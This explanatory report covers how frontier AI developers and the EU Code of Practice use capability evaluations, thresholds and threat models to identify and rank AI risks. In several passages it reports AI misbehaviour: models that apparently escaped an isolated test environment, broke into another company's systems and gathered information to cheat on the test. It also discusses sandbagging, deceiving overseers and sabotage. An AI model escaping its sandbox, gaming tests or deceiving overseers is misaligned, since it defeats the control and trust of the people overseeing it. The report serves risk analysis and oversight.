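# How Capability Evaluations Are Used to Identify and Rank AI Risks

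## What a capability evaluation can and cannot say about risk

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, run these evaluations on subjects like virology, hacking and AI research, usually before a release. They use the results to decide which catastrophic risks a model poses, how serious those risks are and which need safeguards first. Many have published their rules for this in a safety framework, a policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from their models.

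Drawing a conclusion about harm from a test score requires several assumptions, and much of the argument over safety frameworks is about whether they hold.

### Hazard and risk

Risk means the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from international standards and shows how older industries apply it. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

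*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for AI, follows safety engineering in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm. Drain cleaner is a hazard because it can badly burn a child's throat, and a chemist could measure how corrosive it is. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a toddler drinks from the bottle one year in a thousand if it is kept under the sink, and one year in a hundred thousand if it is kept in a locked cupboard. The liquid and the injury are the same in both homes, but the risk is a hundred times higher in the home without the lock, and further chemical tests would not reveal that difference.

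Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) apply the same distinction to AI in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, and that the risk itself also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. Propensities and affordances are sources of risk too. A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. An affordance is what a model's setting lets it do, for example through tools, permissions and access to systems. The same model is more dangerous with administrator rights on a company network than in a chat window. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and give affordances less systematic attention.

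The threshold for catastrophic harm varies. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets it at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The UK's National Risk Register sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

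### Where tests enter the risk management cycle

Risk management is a cycle. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses how likely and how severe they are, evaluates whether they are acceptable, and reduces the ones that are not. It then repeats the process, because the reduced risk also needs assessing. Ziosi and colleagues, following international standards, put a planning stage at the start, in which the organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

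Capability tests can help at each stage. During identification, an unexpected result can point to a danger that nobody had listed. More often, developers start with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where AI would contribute. They then design tests to fit it. Tests matter most during analysis, because AI developers have few past incidents to count and rely mainly on test results. A nuclear engineer, by contrast, can use historical failure rates for components. During evaluation, which here means comparison with criteria rather than testing, developers check the results against capability levels they set in advance. Once safeguards are in place, testers try to get around them, and developers judge what risk remains.

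### From a score to a completed harm

Suppose a model scores well on questions about growing viruses. Whether this makes a deadly attack more likely depends on what the score shows about the model, how much the model's ability would help a particular person, and what else that person would need.

An evaluation score is indirect evidence of a dangerous capability. Testers can't safely ask a model to help release a pathogen, so they use a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one, and assume that skill at one carries over to the other. The score can be too high if the questions were in the training data and the model memorised the answers, or too low if the testers did too little elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get a model to show its full ability in a test.

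Elicitation can greatly affect a model's test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of security flaws called buffer overflows. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task may still have the ability to complete it.

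Safety decisions often need an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but Barnett and Thiergart hold that no amount of testing by present methods can establish in general that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They do allow a narrower claim about misuse by people, for which testers need only be better than the attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Testers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, provided that nobody steals the model. This argument is reasonable for amateur attackers but much weaker for a hostile state, since outsiders cannot know how skilled the state's experts are. The conclusion can also become outdated, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst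 case.

The next step is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other available tools. Inferring uplift from capability requires assuming that the model supplies something this actor lacks and that the actor can get it out of the model. An experienced virologist may gain little from a correct answer that would help a student a great deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, where the value of the rungs AI adds depends on which ones were missing.

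The same guide cites a study in which non-experts tried to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in ten had succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three with the model.

An attacker with a written protocol still has to produce the virus, which includes obtaining materials and doing skilled work by hand. Inferring a completed harm from uplift means assuming that these remaining steps will not stop the attacker. CSIS compares the protocol result with a laboratory trial of 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The trial does not prove that the effect was zero, and its models dated from mid-2025. But the contrast is what one would expect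 if practical work is a separate obstacle.

A little arithmetic shows why the remaining steps matter so much. For a single scenario, expected harm per year can be written as

*expected harm = N × p × D*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Then *p* is about 3%. If a model makes one step certain, *p* doubles to about 6%. Now suppose that one of the other steps, say obtaining a controlled material, succeeds only once in a thousand tries. The same help from the model still doubles *p*, but only from about 0.006% to about 0.013%. A test of the step that the model improves would give the same result in both cases. The sum also treats the steps as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues find in most current risk models and consider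 rarely justified. A model that helps with one step may well help with several.

For some risks, the model itself is the actor. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. The incident resulted from the models' propensity to behave this way and from an affordance the testers had not meant to provide, the route to the internet. It gave no human attacker any uplift. Elicitation is also harder for these risks. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting on its own might use abilities its testers failed to bring out, or might deliberately do badly on the test.

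### The main kinds of test

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems that software can score. It is quick to run, and it makes models easy to compare until it reaches saturation, the point at which models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), traditional tests of broad knowledge were increasingly saturated by April 2026.

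In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists question a model freely to see whether it gives dangerous help or whether they can get around its safeguards. They can adapt to what they find, but the results depend on who they are, what access they have and how long they keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, therefore warns against treating a failure to find problems as proof of low risk.

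In an agent task, the model is given tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and works through many steps alone. This resembles real work more than a quiz does, though a practice system may lack the defenders and complications of a real one.

A controlled trial compares people who have the model with people who do not. It measures uplift directly, while the other methods require evaluators to infer it. The trial is slow and expensive, and its result applies to the kind of people who took part.

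Developers often start with the cheaper tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a typical order. If a new model scores below an older one that the developer already considers safe, testing may stop. If not, testers check whether the model can remove a bottleneck, meaning a skill or piece of knowledge that experts think attackers need but lack. If they find no remaining bottleneck, they may simulate a large part of the attack with human participants. In practice, developers mix these stages or run them in parallel.

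### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. If a model reaches it, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing the model, or in some cases before developing it further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent evaluation organisation METR, compares how developers word their thresholds. One of Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

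Both thresholds describe uplift for a certain kind of person. A quiz score does not measure uplift, so the developer has to judge how high a score would indicate it. Developers often use human expertise as a reference point. If a novice with the model still performs well below an expert on the key tasks, the developer may conclude that the bottleneck remains. This conclusion also assumes that people well short of expert level could not do severe harm.

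Koessler and colleagues considered direct limits on risk more principled than capability thresholds. Under such a limit, a company could, for example, refuse to raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. But they judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base decisions on. The amount of computation used in training is much easier to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Capability was the compromise because it is more closely related to risk than computation is, and easier to test than risk itself. They advised companies to define acceptable risk first, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that company frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk limits, so most thresholds lack the basis that Koessler and colleagues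 recommended. The if-then form still lets a company plan for dangers that do not exist yet without adopting the safeguards too early.

OpenAI's reference to 2021 reflects another choice, which is what to compare a model against. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total level of risk, regardless of how much other models or tools already contribute.

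### How the frameworks developed

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed that developers test models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully, and use the results to guide training, release and security. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk; by December 2025 METR counted twelve that had published one. During 2025 several developers said they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Lawmakers also took up the companies' approach. Developers that follow the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with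 its AI Act, define levels of risk by model capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess capability thresholds, and New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks. By 2026 attention had extended to risk reports, in which developers assess the dangers of their models, including models they use only inside the company.

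## How three developers choose which risks to test for, and why they differ on persuasion

A developer cannot test for every harm its models might cause, so it lists some to test for and leaves the rest to ordinary product safety work. A capability that is not on the list gets no threshold and triggers no required safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published criteria for drawing up the list, and they end up with much the same concerns: weapons and AI systems that humans fail to control. Developers disagree about persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025 and Google DeepMind added a threshold for five months later.

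### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that dates from December 2023. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
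- It is severe.
- It is net new, meaning that the same kind of actor could not cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it chose such a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

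Capabilities that meet all five criteria become tracked categories. OpenAI tests for them before each major release and has safeguards ready for when a model crosses a threshold. Capabilities that don't meet all five but could still contribute to severe harm become research categories, and the company works on threat models and better tests for them. The 2025 revision divided all but one of the original categories between these two groups.

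| Tracked in 2023 | Treatment since April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

OpenAI also created two research categories that concern the tests and safeguards themselves. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model.

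OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how much the second criterion matters. Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive as anything on the tracked list, but OpenAI researches the risk without tracking it. It argues that the knowledge needed to build one is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The list therefore depends on whether OpenAI can test for a danger as well as on how bad the danger is, so it is not a ranking by severity.

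Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented route to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development. The 2023 version also had low and medium levels, which OpenAI dropped because they had played no part in its decisions. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. Fortune reported that some experts welcomed the revision's clearer categories, while others were worried.

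OpenAI was still using Version 2 in September 2026, when it assessed the then-unreleased model Astra against the Critical threshold for hacking. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework.

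OpenAI rewrote the framework later than it had planned. In 2025 it expected to do so before any of its models reached Critical, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. Whether this followed the rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on whether the new controls amount to the safeguards standard that Version 2 had not specified.

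### Anthropic's four priority threats

Anthropic says it chose to focus on a few risks. In an appendix to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it argues that this will produce better safeguards than spreading its attention across many risks, and that some of those safeguards will carry over to other risks.

It looks first for risks that are both highly likely and potentially very damaging. This is based on expected damage, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all of them.

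Suppose (with invented numbers) that one kind of attack has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a year and would kill 10 million people, while another has a one in ten chance and would kill 1,000. The expected deaths are 10,000 a year for the rare attack and 100 for the common one, so the rare attack ranks first. But if its true probability is one in a million, its expected deaths fall to 10 a year and the order reverses. Nobody has good data on the probability of an unprecedented attack, so this kind of ranking can depend on its least certain number. Anthropic says that it sometimes makes rough estimates and sometimes reasons informally. The appendix contains no figures, so outsiders can't check the ranking.

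The other criteria partly make up for this. Anthropic asks whether AI clearly adds to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute. It also compares each scenario with history and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. This guards against giving vivid stories too much weight, though the exception is wide because most AI threat models are meant to provide such a reason. Finally, Anthropic considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and how much warning a threat would give, since prevention matters more when the first sign of danger may be the disaster itself.

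This process yields four threats, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. In one, individuals or small groups with few resources use AI to obtain known weapons. In the other, better-resourced teams use it to create new ones, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic calls this second scenario inherently uncertain, so it is included more because of the possible damage than because of any confident estimate of its likelihood.

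The third threat is automated research and development, in which AI speeds up technical fields so much that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries. Anthropic is most interested in AI research, because faster progress there could produce many of the other risks. AI's role in this threat is clear by definition, but a historical comparison is harder to make, so the threat qualifies only under the exception for cases where AI would break the pattern.

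The fourth is sabotage, and Anthropic's argument for it is the most explicit. A model used heavily by an AI company or a government might tamper with code, research or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic prioritises sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. If a catastrophe has probability *q* and would do damage *D*, its expected damage is *qD*. Raising the probability to 1.5*q* adds 0.5*qD*, so sabotage would be about half as bad in expectation as the catastrophe itself. The calculation is sound, but the result depends on *q*, so any error in the estimate for the other threats carries over to this one. Anthropic adds that the threat becomes plausible once models are about as capable as its own research scientists, because organisations would then give them important work with little oversight. Early work on sabotage would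 also be good practice for later problems.

Anthropic uses its criteria to prioritize threats that could become catastrophic as models improve, even if the current risk is low. In February 2026, it rated the risk from all four threats as low or very low.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are not among the four, although the earlier Anthropic threshold that METR compared with OpenAI's covered them. The appendix does not discuss the omission, but the criteria suggest an explanation. If the main obstacles to a nuclear weapon are fissile material and secret knowledge, as OpenAI argues, AI has no clear role in removing them. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, is easier to build but would usually kill far fewer people, so it ranks low on expected damage. On this reading, the same facts led OpenAI to keep the subject as a research category and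 Anthropic to leave it out of its main analysis.

### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating influence operations, and supporting laws and technical standards that let people see where AI-made content comes from.

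By contrast, Google DeepMind announced a new threshold for manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the threshold puts into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

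Anthropic has no such threshold. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments. Persuasion is not among the four priority threats of 2026, and Anthropic assigns related problems, such as political bias and models that encourage users' delusions, to other research teams.

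OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree less about persuasion than their decisions suggest. Both require the potential harm to be severe, and a model that merely argues well does not reach Google DeepMind's threshold. They differ on whether a developer should test for persuasion while it is still unclear how changing people's minds would lead to catastrophe.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or compete at it. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations measure behaviour, whereas many persuasion studies record only what people say they believe.

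Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's view of it without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. When the chatbot argued openly, a single conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

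Judging by these results, persuasion meets some of OpenAI's criteria better than others. It is clearly measurable, arguably more so than the ability to help with a biological weapon, because testers can ask volunteers to talk to a chatbot and then see what they believe or give, but cannot ask them to build a pathogen. Persuasion also has a fair claim to be net new, since OpenAI's wording counts a change in scale or cost as new. Even if a skilled canvasser were as good as the model, canvassers are few and expensive, while one model can hold a great many conversations at once.

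Severity is much harder to show. A larger donation or a changed opinion is far less severe than thousands of deaths. Persuasion could conceivably lead to harm on that scale, for example through a campaign that sets off a bank run or inflames a conflict, but each later step depends on institutions, rival messages and events that neither experiment was designed to test. Persuasion also fits OpenAI's last criterion poorly, because opinions usually change gradually and opponents can respond, although an election result is difficult to undo. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case, on its own criteria, for not tracking persuasion, and the 2026 experiments do little to weaken it.

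The results also complicate Google DeepMind's definition, which concerns change over a course of interactions. One fear about AI companions and assistants is that small nudges will add up over months. In the eight-week experiment, they barely did. This may be partly because a person who seldom discusses economic policy with a chatbot would have met few of its arguments. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election if it reached millions of people and carried over into votes. The strong effect came from open argument, which requires the persuader to first get people to have the conversation.

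Another gap is that researchers measured persuasion, while Google DeepMind wants to prevent manipulation. Persuasion includes giving people good reasons, but manipulation, in the usual sense, works by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A model could beat a debate champion by drawing on more relevant facts, so a high persuasion score does not show that it is unusually good at manipulating people. The covert chatbot came closer to manipulation because it hid its purpose, and it had the weaker effect.

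OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release does not depend on the definition of severe harm. If leading models can already out-argue experts, another test before release will mostly confirm what the developer knows, and it is more useful for investigators to look for influence campaigns in actual use. But they find a campaign only after it has started. They also cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own computers, and they may be poorly placed to notice influence that comes from the model or its developer. Google DeepMind's approach is better for those cases because the developer must consider the model's ability to persuade before giving up control of it.

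OpenAI may also have applied its standard unevenly. AI self-improvement, like persuasion, does not injure anyone directly. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a sudden acceleration could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, and because its oversight might not keep up. OpenAI could reply that a loss of oversight would weaken its protection against every other danger. That is a real difference, but OpenAI could still have made persuasion a research category as a middle course. Parts of persuasion did return under other names, in cases where the model itself manipulates the people meant to control it. OpenAI's category for long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), and its category for undermining safeguards includes deception. Anthropic's sabotage threat likewise covers models that manipulate decisions inside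 a company or government.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws such as California's. The list includes harmful manipulation, which the European Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess. The new framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does, using the California law's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Both documents apply, and when OpenAI (2026) announced the new one, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

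OpenAI listed manipulation because of the law but did little to rank it. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, it defines three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it sets no tiers, calls its approach exploratory and repeats its earlier view that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

### Whether the categories come before the threat models

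Critics suspect that developers choose the risk categories first and work out the threat models afterwards. If so, the threat models justify an existing list, and because the tests follow that list, developers won't test for a danger that nobody thought of at the start.

The dates give this some support. OpenAI named its tracked categories in December 2023 and published the five criteria 16 months later. All three areas it now tracks descend from the original four. Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Such borrowing spreads good ideas, but it can also give several companies the same blind spots. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on thezvi, that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas.

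The criteria did change OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI removed one category, moved another partly into research, and split a third because its parts called for different tests. A company that only wanted to defend its original choices could have written criteria that all four categories met. The criteria also require a causal path to harm and a plausible threat model before OpenAI tracks a risk, so on paper, at least some threat modelling comes first. Anthropic gives a specific argument for how sabotage would cause harm and how large that harm would be.

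Starting from a list is sensible. Biological weapons were a known danger long before language models, and a company shouldn't ignore them until its own analysis rediscovers them. The greater weakness is that developers have no dependable way to add to the list. They could let experts explore a model without telling them which dangers to look for, or study incidents and surprising test results for signs of new ones. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep searching for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. Version 2 is vaguer, providing for periodic reviews of its categories and a holistic assessment of risk.

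OpenAI's list of risks already included the danger behind the 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Version 2 warned that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past monitoring and sandboxing (the isolation of a model from other systems), which would weaken OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The problem came later, in how OpenAI monitored its models. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It then extended the monitoring, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The incident could still have happened if OpenAI had only improved its search for unknown risks.

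### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure how well companies' published policies handle these tasks. In December 2025 they scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. The researchers published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with the passages and reasoning behind each one.

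Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification, which includes sorting known risks, searching for unknown ones and modelling how each could lead to harm. Most companies scored close to zero on the search for unknown risks, which is the best evidence for the objection about fixed categories.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best company on each criterion. For risk identification, it would score 47%. For example, if one company scores 40 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0 and 60, they average 20 and 30, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 50. The gap between 16% and 47% suggests that many companies could improve substantially by adopting what a competitor already does. The remaining gap to 100% reflects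 practices that no company had fully adopted, or demands that may not suit AI.

The combined figure probably overstates the industry's performance somewhat. Scoring involves judgement, as Stelling and colleagues accept, and the highest of twelve scores tends to be one that was set too high. Suppose that all twelve companies deserved 20 on some criterion and that the scorers' errors were spread evenly between ten points too low and ten points too high. The best of the twelve scores would then average about 28. This problem affects the medians less.

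The standard is also open to dispute. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, and they took their benchmark from a 2025 proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the scorers. A company with a different idea of good risk management would lose points for it. The percentages depend on the weights, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires. The researchers note that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

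More importantly, they scored written commitments, which can differ from what companies do. A developer might run an excellent search for unknown dangers without including it in its framework, or promise a search and do it badly. Anthropic published its prioritisation criteria two months after the scoring, in a risk report rather than its framework, so a repeat of the exercise that looked only at frameworks could miss them. California law may also encourage companies to leave commitments out, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will", even though wording like "may consider" earned low scores.

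## The European Code of Practice: a required procedure for identifying risks

A company that writes its own safety framework decides which risks to look for and how thoroughly. The European Union limits that choice. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code describes one way to do it. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts drafted the relevant part, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs must complete the chapter's full procedure at least before it puts a model on the market, and must run lighter tests throughout the model's life (Measure 1.2).

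The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that use the model. A harm that a small, old model could cause just as easily may therefore fall outside the definition, even if it is serious.

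### Compiling the list

A signatory starts by compiling "a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic" (Measure 2.1). Appendix 1.1 gives five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It adds examples that signatories must draw on, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The signatory must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own or similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises signatories.

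It then works out which of these risks are systemic. Appendix 1.2 distinguishes essential features, which come from the legal definition, from contributing features, such as harm that is fast-moving or hard to reverse. A slow, reversible harm can therefore qualify as systemic, though OpenAI's criteria would exclude it.

Four risks skip this sorting. Appendix 1.4 names them, and every signatory must include them:

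- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control:** humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

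Signatories must therefore assess manipulation even if, like OpenAI, they doubt that it is among the most severe risks. They must also include nuclear weapons, even though the subject is hard to study outside a classified setting, which was OpenAI's reason for not tracking them. Measure 3.2 suggests a partial solution to this difficulty, "proxy evaluations for classified materials".

### Capabilities, propensities, affordances and context

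To analyse a risk, a signatory must also consider its possible sources, which Appendix 1.3 divides into three groups. The first is capabilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, planning over long periods and automating AI research. The second is propensities, such as acting against human intent, colluding with other models and discriminating. The third is affordances and the wider context, including the model's tools and computing power, how the company releases it, how closely people supervise it, how easily someone could remove its guardrails, how many people use it, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

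Suppose that a model can break into one in 20 of the computer systems it attacks, and that one user in 1,000 is hostile (both numbers are invented). The table shows how many break-ins would result under four kinds of access.

| How people can use the model | Hostile users | Systems each attacks per month | Attacks that safeguards stop | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, 1,000 users | 1 | 20 | None | 1 |
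| Tools for running attacks automatically, 1,000 users | 1 | 2,000 | None | 100 |
| The same tools, 1 million users, misuse filters | 1,000 | 2,000 | 99% | 1,000 |
| The same tools, 1 million users who download the model and remove the filters | 1,000 | 2,000 | None | 100,000 |

The capability is the same in every row, so a test would give 5% each time, but the number of break-ins varies by a factor of 100,000 because of differences in tools, access and safeguards. The calculation ignores defenders, who could use the same model to find and fix their own flaws. In practice, better tools would also raise the success rate, so capabilities and affordances are harder to separate than the appendix suggests.

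Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to neglect the third group in their frameworks. They warn that this can hide how access and integration with other software affect the real risk. They classify this as an implementation problem, meaning that experts broadly agree on what companies should do but companies do not yet do it. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the review may be biased towards its categories. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's published thresholds are consistent with the finding, since they mostly describe what a model could do or help someone do. A company may still consider access carefully when it decides how to release a model, even if its framework includes little about it.

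### From scenarios to an estimate

For each risk on its list, a signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). The Code requires an "appropriate" number and level of detail but sets no minimum. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal group with little expertise using a model to attack hospitals that run outdated software.

Testing the model cannot reveal some of the facts needed to assess this scenario, such as how many hospitals run the software, how quickly they install fixes and how many such groups exist. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather this "model-independent information", and suggests methods such as literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and public consultations. Ziosi and colleagues caution that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may contain the most publicized events rather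 than the most likely or most severe ones.

The Code then requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" (Measure 3.2) and include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This partly addresses the weakest area of company frameworks, the search for unknown risks, but the Code requires the testing only for risks already on the list. A surprising result should still inform the next round of identification.

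Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. This is close to the limited goal that Barnett and Thiergart considered achievable. Testers must also give the model the same tools and software that the company expects people to use with it, so a company that plans to sell a model as a coding agent cannot test it only in a chat window. Appendix 3.5 also requires testing by independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

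Measure 3.2 refers to the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" seems to allow a signatory to test only capabilities.

The signatory then models the risk by tracing the paths from the model to the harm (Measure 3.3), and estimates "the probability and severity of harm" (Measure 3.4). The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". Allowing one-word estimates is understandable because quantitative methods for AI risk are still new, but these estimates are hard to challenge, since two companies could use the same word for very different levels of danger.

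### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must set measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", with at least one tier above the level its model has reached (Measure 4.1). It may add propensities or risk estimates to the definitions. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The signatory must include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation or failed safeguards, and explain how its criteria keep the risk acceptable. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before going ahead (Measure 4.2).

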